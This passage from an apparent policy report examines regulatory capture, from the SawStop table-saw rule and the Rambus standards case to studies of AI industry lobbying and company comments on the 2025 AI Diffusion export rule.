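SawStop predicted that the rule would add no more than $150 to the price of a bench saw, the cheapest type. The Power Tool Institute, the trade group for SawStop's competitors, predicted $100 to $800. The commission based its low estimate on SawStop's figure and its high estimate on the institute's. After adding replacement parts and the loss to customers priced out of the market, it put the cost at $338 to $1,210 a saw. The expected benefit was about $3,150 a saw, so the rule looked worthwhile even on its opponents' forecast. This result depends on the commission's view that the new guards had done little to reduce the risk. Its own study of a single year suggested that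 they had reduced it greatly, in which case the benefit would be much smaller.

Neither figure included patent royalties. The commission could not estimate them, and it treated them as a transfer between parties, not a cost to society. That is standard accounting, but the size of the royalties would largely decide which manufacturers survived. The commission described the technology as "dominated by a single supplier". It expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and small manufacturers to leave the market if they could not get a licence.

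SawStop had already shown that it would enforce its patents. After Bosch released a rival system, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which barred imports of the Bosch saws in January 2017, four months before the CPSC proposed its rule. Competitors told the CPSC that SawStop had refused them licences or asked for excessive royalties, and Stanley Black & Decker wanted any rule to include a commitment to license on fair terms. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes a competitor's comment that attributes to Gass the words "we've tried to patent everything that we could". SawStop's supporters could answer that the same industry had turned down a licence twenty years earlier, and both accounts may be true.

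In February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to give up one patent, number 9,724,840, on the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called that patent their main obstacle. The offer would do little for competitors if other patents also blocked them. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"*, pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents. They published their statement a week after SawStop sued Felder, whose technology the commission's staff had named as a potential competitor. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* adds that some patents appeared to cover almost any system that reacts quickly enough, whatever its design. If so, SawStop could have controlled who was able to comply with the rule, even though the rule never mentioned its technology.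 The institute is an interested party, and only a court could settle how far the patents reach.

In August 2025, under new leadership, the commission announced that it would drop the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* gave general reasons for dropping this and several other rules, such as unnecessary costs, less consumer choice and less competition. The Federal Register (2025) records the formal withdrawal on 29 September, and any new attempt must start with a new proposal. The withdrawal left no federal requirement 22 years after the petition. It removed the risk that regulation would create a monopoly, but gave up most of the expected reduction in injuries. One of the broad patents the institute had complained about was due to expire in 2026.

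### Rambus and the undisclosed patents

SawStop's patents were public, and anyone could argue about them before the commission decided. In the memory chip industry, the companies that wrote a standard learned of a member's patent claims only after adopting the standard.

Rambus designs memory technology and licenses its patents to chipmakers for royalties. Its founders filed a broad patent application in 1990, and the company then joined JEDEC, the industry committee that sets standards for memory chips. As Troutman's *Antitrust* explains, JEDEC's guidelines told members to reveal patents and applications that would affect a standard. Before JEDEC approved a standard, the owners of any patents in it had to agree to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Rambus did not reveal its plans. It left the committee and in 1999 began telling chipmakers that the standard designs they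 were producing used its inventions. By then the chipmakers could not easily change the design.

Willkie's *Court of Appeals Reverses FTC Decision in Rambus* (2008) records that an administrative judge at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, dismissed the agency's case against Rambus in 2004, partly because he found that Rambus had not broken JEDEC's disclosure rules. The commissioners overruled him in August 2006, holding unanimously that Rambus had broken the law against monopolisation by failing to disclose its intentions, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Rambus Decision Concerning Patent Holder's Behavior in Standard Setting Process*. In February 2007 they ordered Rambus to license the technology and capped its royalties.

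A federal appeals court set that decision aside in April 2008. The FTC had concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would have either chosen another technology or first demanded fair licensing terms, but the FTC could not establish which. The court held that Rambus's secrecy would have harmed competition only if it had kept JEDEC from choosing another technology. If JEDEC would only have demanded fair terms, the secrecy merely let Rambus earn more from the same technology. The court reasoned that "high prices and constrained output tend to attract competitors, not to repel them". It also doubted whether JEDEC's rules were clear enough to show that Rambus had broken them. In 2009 the Supreme Court declined the FTC's request to review the ruling.

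ConsortiumInfo's *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, by a specialist in standards, criticises this reasoning. High prices attract competitors when customers can switch, but a manufacturer whose chip must work with everyone else's cannot drop part of the standard. The objection is strong, but the FTC still had to show what the standards committee would have done with information it never received.

### Who can use the required technology

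JEDEC could at least demand fair licences as a condition of adopting a standard, but the CPSC could not. When commenters asked for an open licence to the table saw technology, the commission replied that its governing law gave it no power to license patents or control prices. It could only delay the rule for three years and hope that competing devices would appear. SawStop could have made a binding offer covering every patent a competitor would need, but it offered only one patent.

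The Montreal Protocol left buyers with more choice because it restricted CFCs without requiring any particular replacement. Some of DuPont's customers bought the new chemicals, but many users of one important CFC solvent switched to other solvents or changed their production methods to need less solvent. DuPont had to compete for the business that the treaty created. Under the table saw rule, SawStop might have collected a royalty from its competitors on every saw they sold. A rule on chip location checks could resemble either case, depending on whether several suppliers can meet it without one company's permission.

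## Studies of influence: interviews, news coverage and public comments

The table saw rule and the Rambus case each concern one company and one technology. AI policy researchers have looked for patterns across many companies, mainly by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles and analysing public comments to agencies.

### What policy experts report

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. The lead author showed each interviewee a list of channels through which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered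 most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who in turn influence officials | 10 |
| Information management: withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Status: officials deferring to admired executives or engineers | 7 |
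| Media capture: influencing journalists or news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: swamping officials with material | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction: stalling a committee or agency | 1 |

The answers about agenda-setting are the most relevant to technical proposals. Interviewees described companies that set the starting point for regulation by publishing their own safety policies, or that choose the metrics officials use to judge harm. One said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds" because they can produce more statistics than their critics.

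These counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether any policy changed as a result. The list may have prompted people to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of. A bigger gap, for chip rules at least, is that nobody in the sample is described as working for an executive agency, where officials write the export controls. Company staff could have said what they had asked for and why, although they would have had reasons to play it down.

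Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules to gain an advantage over competitors. One of the three thought AI developers were not trying to do this, because their products were not yet a commercial success. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker now that the leading developers sell their models to many customers.

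A former congressional staffer described something very close to raising rivals' costs. The staffer said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should achieve, and their interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but people also mentioned goals such as innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment, which can conflict with one another. Carpenter's standard of proof for capture requires showing that a rule departs from the public interest, and anyone trying to show this would first have to choose among these goals.

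### Counting mechanisms in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and recorded which ones appeared in 100 news articles. The list covers direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate; influence over other companies; evasion of existing law; and attempts to shape research and public debate.

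Birhane and colleagues chose the articles in two ways. For ten months, seven researchers met weekly to discuss news reports about AI regulation that they had come across, and they drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had collected. The other 75 come from the news agency Reuters. To find these, the team searched Google News for AI policy stories around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles with words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "regulat" in the title, which left 683. They then judged the titles for relevance and credibility, which left 181, and sampled 75 of those.

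The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. Efforts to shape the debate were common, as were violations or strained readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Because of how the articles were selected, these figures can't show that capture is present in 89% of cases. Reuters covers disputes, not rules that an agency drafts quietly and nobody contests, and the title filter then favoured stories about large companies and regulation. The researchers deliberately chose articles about capture for their own collection. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. AI companies file lobbying reports every quarter, so the 3% must mostly reflect what Reuters chose to cover.

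Birhane and colleagues count lobbying as a mechanism of capture regardless of what the company asked for, so lobbying for an excellent safety test would add as much to the total as lobbying to abolish the test.

Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for the remaining 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. That is a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but another team using the same list might well reach a different total.

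Birhane and colleagues write that their study is descriptive and does not try to measure the extent of capture, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their counts don't justify. The number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, but this could mean that companies were doing more or that reporters were paying closer attention. The list of mechanisms is probably the most useful result, since it includes conduct that an official would never see by reading a docket.

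### Safety techniques as arguments against rules

A company can also influence regulation through the technology it builds. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Their analysis is qualitative and examines how techniques that companies present as protective affect those companies' legal obligations.

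Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, using encrypted data so that neither company saw the other's customer records. Privacy laws often apply only to data that can identify a person, and Google argued that the encryption kept such data hidden. The arrangement gave customers some protection, but it also gave Google a detailed record of which advertisements worked.

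Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Several developers have published policies that commit them to adding safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in such tests. Yew and Judge argue that these policies present the industry as the technical authority and make voluntary commitments look like a substitute for binding rules. When governments have considered legislation, the same companies have stressed how immature the tests are. Anthropic's 2024 response to a California safety bill cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI told a US agency in 2023 that government should focus on maturing such evaluations.

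Yet in their safety policies, Anthropic describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI describes its evaluations as "science-backed". The two positions may be consistent. A company might trust a test to guide its own engineers, who can change it next month, and still not want a legislature to write it into law. But both positions suit the company, since a reliable test supports self-regulation and an unreliable one is a reason to delay legislation.

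Yew and Judge offer a possible explanation of the companies' conduct, with examples picked to illustrate it. They say they are not arguing that these techniques fail to protect people. They did not look for cases where a company asked for its own tests to become compulsory, and such cases would be needed to find out how often the explanation holds.

### What companies put in their comments

Public comments are easier to study than private influence because anyone can read them and companies sign them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected comments from 40 US federal dockets on AI, some for proposed rules and others for requests for information. They included only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

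The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files they could not read as text. That left 2,664. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to extract the citations. In a test on comments that people had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about a fifth of what it returned did not match the hand-marked ones.

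Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. Government bodies, universities, civil society organisations and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The table gives the study's estimates as the number of citations in a comment of typical length. It also shows the findings on self-citation, which means citing work by someone at the commenter's own organisation.

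| Commenter | Citations in a typical comment | Share of cited research that was its own | Preprints among its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Government body | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Trade group | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Business | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Individual | 2.5 | not given | not given |

According to the discussion section of one preprint (a paper put online before passing peer review), businesses are the most likely to cite their own research, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Businesses cited their own research 117 times out of 748 (16%), while universities did so 462 times out of 1,146 (40%). The university figure is higher partly because a professor who cites a colleague in another department counts as citing the university's own work. Universities also produce more research.

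Businesses stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 75 of the 117 papers. An official reading such a comment would often be looking at company research that no outside reviewer had approved. But the sample is small, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 41.9% of all research that commenters cited, and after adjusting for comment length and differences between organisations, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters. Of the preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a reviewed journal or conference.

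Self-citation depended more on the individual organisation than on its type. Only 38 commenters made about 55% of all self-citations, counting websites as well as research papers. Of these, 13 were civil society organisations, 10 were businesses, 9 were universities and 6 were trade groups. An earlier study of food companies' submissions to international health consultations found that industry cited its own evidence more than other groups cited theirs, and Tran and colleagues had expected the same in AI.

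Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right if information capture means burying officials in references, but less convincing if it means controlling the facts that officials need. For example, a chipmaker might write that its location method is accurate to within 100 kilometres, based on its own tests, and cite nothing. An official may have no other figure to rely on, yet the comment would count as containing no evidence. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, an obvious place for a company to put its measurements.

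The citation counts have other weaknesses. More than half of the citations were to websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company blog. The researchers did not examine why commenters cited a source, so a paper that a commenter attacked counts the same as one the commenter relied on. The paper refers to 40 dockets, but one of its statistical models covers all 2,664 comments and lists only 26 dockets, so some dockets probably contributed no comments long enough to use.

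One study calls civil society organisations "honest brokers", a term for advisers who widen an official's range of choices, because they cited every kind of source heavily. The label is too strong, because a campaign group can cite forty sources that all support the same position, and civil society organisations were the largest group among the 38 heaviest self-citers.

### Whether comments change rules

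Comments can shape rules only if agencies take them into account, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Tran and colleagues summarise several of the main studies. Early ones found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, using more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

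Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 is more sceptical about the influence of comments. In roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text had not changed. Agencies often turned down the very requests they cited, above all when a well-funded group had made them. Love's explanation is that citing comments helps an agency defend its rule if someone sues, and the agency can do so without giving up control of the policy.

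Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to high-quality comments than to comments from powerful members such as committee chairs. But Kinnard measured response by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love's evidence suggests that most cited comments come with no change to the rule.

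Agencies also respond differently depending on what a commenter asks for. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, studied the rules with the largest economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. A vendor may therefore do better by presenting its request as a clarification than by openly asking for a different rule. The two can be hard to distinguish in technical rules, because a clearer definition of "chip" or "test" also determines who has to comply.

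Attributing a change to a comment is harder than counting changes. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Andrew Leahey analyzed hundreds of rules and found that only about a third of the obligations in a proposed rule survive unchanged, and that most disappear. So a company that asked an agency to drop a requirement would often appear to have succeeded even if nobody had read its comment. The company may also have asked for something it already knew the agency was planning, or made its case in a meeting that the docket does not record.

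*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines a random sample of 182 rulemakings and finds that tribal governments and community groups facing pollution were among the least likely to get the policy changes they sought. Forming alliances may help, as the Niskanen Center reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisation. That fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists.

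Tran and colleagues cite two studies on the quality of evidence in public comments. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, though some may have preferred that answer to admitting that political pressure counted. A study of comments to the Food and Drug Administration on tobacco rules found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or whose producers had a conflict of interest. If the same happened with AI rules, officials who looked for data would often get it from the side with money at stake.

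Most of these studies describe public comment, a procedure that agencies now use less. In *Access Denied*, a report from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment on 182 of them. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a broader effort to limit public participation that involves all three branches of government. Studies of comments can't detect influence on rules issued without a comment period, including export rules like the one on the H200.

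### Where the designs agree and clash

The interviews and the comments both give little evidence that companies overload officials with information. Overloading came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and businesses in Tran and colleagues' sample cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Companies withholding information or releasing it selectively came up in nine interviews. The comments cannot be used to confirm or refute those nine accounts, because a comment that left out an unfavourable test result would look just like a short comment with few citations.

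The interviews and the public comments give different pictures of academic research. Interviewees named academic capture as an important channel of influence in ten interviews, but in the comments universities seem to be the best source of outside evidence, citing research about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by employer and did not check who had funded the work they cited, so a university paper funded by an AI company would count as university evidence. Checking the AI comments for conflicts of interest, as the tobacco researchers did, would show whether universities still cite more independent research than businesses.

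The interviews, the news study, and Yew and Judge's analysis mostly describe companies trying to weaken or avoid regulation. That may be the main pattern, but all of them could easily miss a company that profits from a strict rule. Wei and colleagues' categories of industry actor include hardware producers, cloud companies and venture capital firms, but not compliance suppliers. The narratives in the news study are arguments against regulation. Tran and colleagues put every business in one group, so a chipmaker that opposes location checks would be averaged together with a company that sells them.

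The findings on business influence are the hardest to reconcile. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses sway agencies more than others do, and the former EPA officials said they valued data, yet businesses cite less evidence in AI dockets than any other kind of organisation. Businesses may be supplying data in ways that a citation count misses, such as attachments and meetings. Their influence may come from something else, such as the threat of a lawsuit, or they may have less influence over AI rules than over the older rules Yackee studied. Tran and colleagues could not test these possibilities because many of the dockets they examined have not yet produced a regulation.

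## Rival submissions on one export rule: the AI Diffusion Rule

Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers all took public positions on the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. This allows a closer comparison than averages over dozens of dockets, which don't show what any one company wanted.

### How the rule worked

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement for most countries. Buyers in the United States' 18 closest partners faced no limits. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo could buy effectively nothing. All other countries went into a middle tier, which put Poland and India alongside Singapore and Saudi Arabia. A buyer's tier depended on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research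 firm SemiAnalysis, point out that the rule therefore treated Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, as a Chinese buyer.

The bureau set the limits in total processing performance. This is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 has an advertised speed of 1,978.9 with 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831.

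A buyer in a middle-tier country could get chips in several ways:

- **Small orders.** One buyer could receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence, and 26,900,000 ÷ 15,831 is about 1,700 H100s. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, this limit covered the buyer's whole corporate group and all its suppliers together.
- **Licences under a national cap.** Each country could receive 790 million units from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, officials would presume approval up to the cap and refusal beyond it. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap, according to the White House (2025).
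- **Approved-company status.** A company from the United States or a close partner could apply for worldwide approval, which mainly suited large cloud companies. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half at home. A separate status let a company build up to 320,000 H100s' worth of capacity in one named country.

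Chips sold to approved companies did not count against the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

### Who asked for what

Two of the positions come from the rule's docket. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, filed on 15 April, a month before the deadline. Anthropic filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April.

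OpenAI (Lehane, 2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) had already commented on the rule in March, in a separate docket on the White House's planned AI strategy. The trade association TechNet (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary the same month.

The remaining companies published their objections themselves. Oracle's executive vice president attacked a draft twice before the rule came out, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) and *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025). NVIDIA claimed in a January 2025 statement that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", but proposed no specific changes. Microsoft published *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* in February.

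| | Country tiers and caps | Small orders | Cloud status and security standards | Bureau's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep; let countries earn more chips through agreements | Lower the limit | No specific request | Raise |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | "Rethink" | Limit already outdated | Status favours a few large companies | Doubts the bureau can enforce the rule |
| Microsoft | Abolish caps; move allies out of the middle tier | No request | Keep the standards | Raise |
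| Glueck (Oracle) | Control only high-risk uses | Limit too low to be useful | Standard too demanding | No request |
| Lehane (OpenAI) | Keep tiers; enlarge the top one and end caps there | No request | Add conditions, including limits on Chinese products | No request |
| Google | Says the rule burdens US cloud companies | No request | No specific request | Raise |
| TechNet | Replace caps with agreements | More flexibility | Clear standards instead of computing limits | Raise |

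### What the requests would do

A national cap limits how many chips a country can divert to China or use on behalf of Chinese customers. It also limits honest buyers, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that India and Luxembourg had the same allowance. Removing the caps would bring more sales to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which earned more abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). It would also give Microsoft more room to expand in places such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, where it had data centres.

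Keeping the caps would suit Anthropic as a buyer of chips. Anthropic told the bureau that American AI developers could not get enough chips. A chip that can't go to India may go to an American data centre instead. Anthropic presented this as a national benefit, arguing that foreign governments that wanted large-scale computing would have to invest in the United States. Amazon and Google, which the SemiAnalysis team expected to gain from the cloud status, are major investors in Anthropic.

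Anthropic and TechNet both recommended agreements between governments, but for opposite purposes. Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign one before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. TechNet wanted agreements to replace the caps and give countries more chips.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just under the limit of the small-order exemption, which it valued at about $40 million. The exemption already blocked the simplest version of this, because the limit applied to a corporate group's total for the year. Exporters also couldn't use the exemption for sales through distributors, according to a US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. A smuggler would therefore need several shell companies with hidden owners, which is plausible. Patel and colleagues expected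 small smugglers to carry on, though with more of a paper trail.

A lower limit would therefore probably have made smuggling somewhat harder, while burdening the universities and hospitals that the White House expected to use the exemption. It would have cost Nvidia some sales and Anthropic almost nothing. However, Anthropic did not propose a number. It suggested that an existing committee of four government departments choose one after weighing smuggling against trade.

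The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the cloud status appeared designed to create "a global oligopoly". There was a security case for the status, since officials can watch a few audited companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. But meeting the security standards was largely a fixed cost, which weighs most on small companies. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to dislike the status, because a few huge customers can bargain for lower prices.

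Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and remove the limits on quantity. Strict standards would help prevent theft and smuggling. This would also have removed the part of the rule that constrained Microsoft and kept the part that smaller competitors would find hardest to meet. Oracle's Glueck opposed the main standard, FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. Oracle had already been through the FedRAMP High approval process, so it could have backed the standard as a barrier to newcomers. But most commercial data centres did not meet the standard, and changing them would have been expensive.

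OpenAI's request for limits on Chinese products is the clearest case of a company proposing a burden for its rivals. Lehane suggested barring data centres in trusted countries from using Chinese equipment and Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". He also wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. The proposal has a security purpose, since foreign equipment can expose data centres to spying. But Lehane singled out DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose free models compete with OpenAI's, and based his warning on what the Chinese government could compel it to do, not on known tampering. OpenAI also wanted government support for security features built into chips.

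Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and TechNet all wanted more resources for the bureau. More resources would help it catch smugglers whatever the limits were and, as Microsoft noted, speed up approvals, which benefits sellers. Google, which sells AI tools, added that the bureau should use advanced AI tools to monitor supply chains. The companies disagreed about the caps, so their agreement here counts in the request's favour, although taxpayers would have paid for it. The administration had recently decided to cut the bureau's budget by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*.

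### How well interest predicts position

Chipmakers predictably opposed the caps, but the cloud companies' positions are harder to explain. Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", because all three could qualify for the special status and many of their competitors could not. Yet Microsoft lobbied against the rule before it was published, according to Fortune, and Google criticised it afterwards.

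That falls short of Carpenter's standard for proving capture, because Microsoft's known actions are evidence against it. The rule may still have favoured Microsoft over smaller cloud companies.

Microsoft's public tone changed. In January 2025, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025), it was "confident" that it could "comply fully" with the rule. A month later it warned that the rule would be a gift to China's AI sector. These statements could both be true, since a company can obey a rule that costs it business. SemiAnalysis calculated that Microsoft's planned data centres in Malaysia would take it right up to the rule's limits, and that Oracle was already far over them. An advantage over competitors may be worth less to a company than the sales it would lose under the rule.

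OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test because their businesses are similar. Both need scarce chips and compete with Chinese developers, so both had a reason to favour tight caps. Anthropic favoured them, but OpenAI wanted more countries to have unlimited access. Lehane described export policy in terms of the "Total Addressable Market", meaning all the customers American AI companies could reach, which suggests that OpenAI cared more about foreign sales than about the competition for chips. But that explanation was made after the fact, and if OpenAI had asked for tighter caps, its need for chips would have explained that equally well.

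Few of the companies asked for rules that would have hurt their own business much. Anthropic supported export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have covered the kind of product it makes, and Microsoft accepted strict rules for its own data centres. These positions deserve some extra weight, but not much. SemiAnalysis expected the leading AI developers to have little trouble getting licences to export weights, because their security was already strong.

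### Which factual claims hold up

Glueck dismissed concerns about chip diversion as "unfounded", arguing that suppliers tightly controlled where the chips went. Anthropic described a large smuggling trade, including an alleged $390 million scheme in Singapore. Later evidence favours Anthropic. The US charges of March 2026 involve about $2.5 billion worth of servers, although they are still allegations.

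Some of Anthropic's examples were weak, however. The smuggler who faked a pregnancy was carrying ordinary Intel processors, as the title of Anthropic's own source shows. The 53,000 chips that reached China through South Korea were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost more than $20,000 by Anthropic's figures, so those were not the kind of chip the rule targeted.

The 2026 charges also don't show that the limit on small orders was too high. A smuggler could split $2.5 billion in purchases into about 60 orders of $40 million, or make them all through one large buyer that officials had approved. A lower limit would help only against the first method.

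The Semiconductor Industry Association was right that chips were outgrowing the limits. Patel and colleagues calculated that a national cap of 49,901 H100s would cover only 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The cap still allowed the same computing power, but demand for it was rising quickly. Anthropic counted this as an advantage of the rule, since restricted countries would fall further behind each year.

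The association also warned that one giant cloud company could use up a country's whole cap, but that would be true only of a company without approved status, since approved companies' chips did not count toward the cap. It complained that the government had held no formal consultation, while the White House described ten months of "engagements" that included industry. Both accounts can be true, because private meetings are not a formal comment period.

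Glueck claimed that the draft would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80%. The SemiAnalysis team's data make this very unlikely, because most existing and planned AI data-centre capacity was in the top tier, where buyers faced no caps. The team expected the rule to move chips between countries and companies, but thought it might not reduce total shipments much.

Nobody can test the more important prediction, that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, because the bureau never enforced the caps. Anthropic argued that Chinese chips were too poor a substitute, citing figures in which Huawei's 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Independent analysts disagreed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that middle-tier countries might move towards open-source AI, with China as the main contributor, while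 SemiAnalysis rejected the argument that China could use the rule to gain influence abroad.

### What followed, and who can take credit

On 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period closed, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau promised a formal notice and a replacement. In July 2026 the bureau's Federal Register entry still linked the rule to an agenda item titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule may therefore have ended through non-enforcement rather than formal repeal.

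The companies that wanted the caps removed got that result, but the filings probably did not decide it. Export Compliance Daily reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who went on to lead the bureau, told senators in February 2025 that he had reservations about the rule. The submissions did not come until March and April. Senate Republicans and EU officials had also criticised the rule. Earlier lobbying by Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had failed to stop the previous administration, and the main thing that changed afterwards was the administration itself.

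Here too, similar wording is not evidence of industry influence. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", but it was quoting a January White House fact sheet.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, links the rescission to large AI deals with Gulf states and to a strategy of promoting American AI abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which described competing factions within the administration, had instead recommended keeping some form of country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland and stronger action against smuggling. That recommendation combines parts of what OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each wanted, and it is the closest thing to an outside benchmark for the public interest in this case.

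The January 2026 policy on sales to China went much further than undoing the caps. A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to limit Poland to about 50,000 H100s over three years. Now it would consider licences to sell China the H200, which has the same advertised computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The bureau expected the change to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. It kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting the chips for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

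Nvidia stood to gain from those sales. Anthropic, as an American buyer, gained priority for supplies, but its Chinese rivals gained access to better chips, which Anthropic had argued against. Because there was no comment period, the public record can't show whether Nvidia asked for the policy.

At the end of 2026, the case-by-case policy still governs these sales to China, and the caps remain unenforced. In March, press reports described a draft replacement that would require clearance for foreign purchases of more than 1,000 chips and agreements between governments for the largest purchases. The draft looks like a partial success for Anthropic, which had asked for a limit below 1,700 chips and more use of such agreements. But the 2025 rule already provided for these agreements, and officials could have chosen a lower limit for their own reasons.

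Oracle's position has been consistent under both administrations. *How we win* (Glueck, 2026) opposed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. This consistency makes it less likely that Oracle's 2025 objections were a tactic aimed at one president, but Oracle's interest in renting out chips also stayed the same.

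## Chip location tracking: makers, sellers and lawmakers

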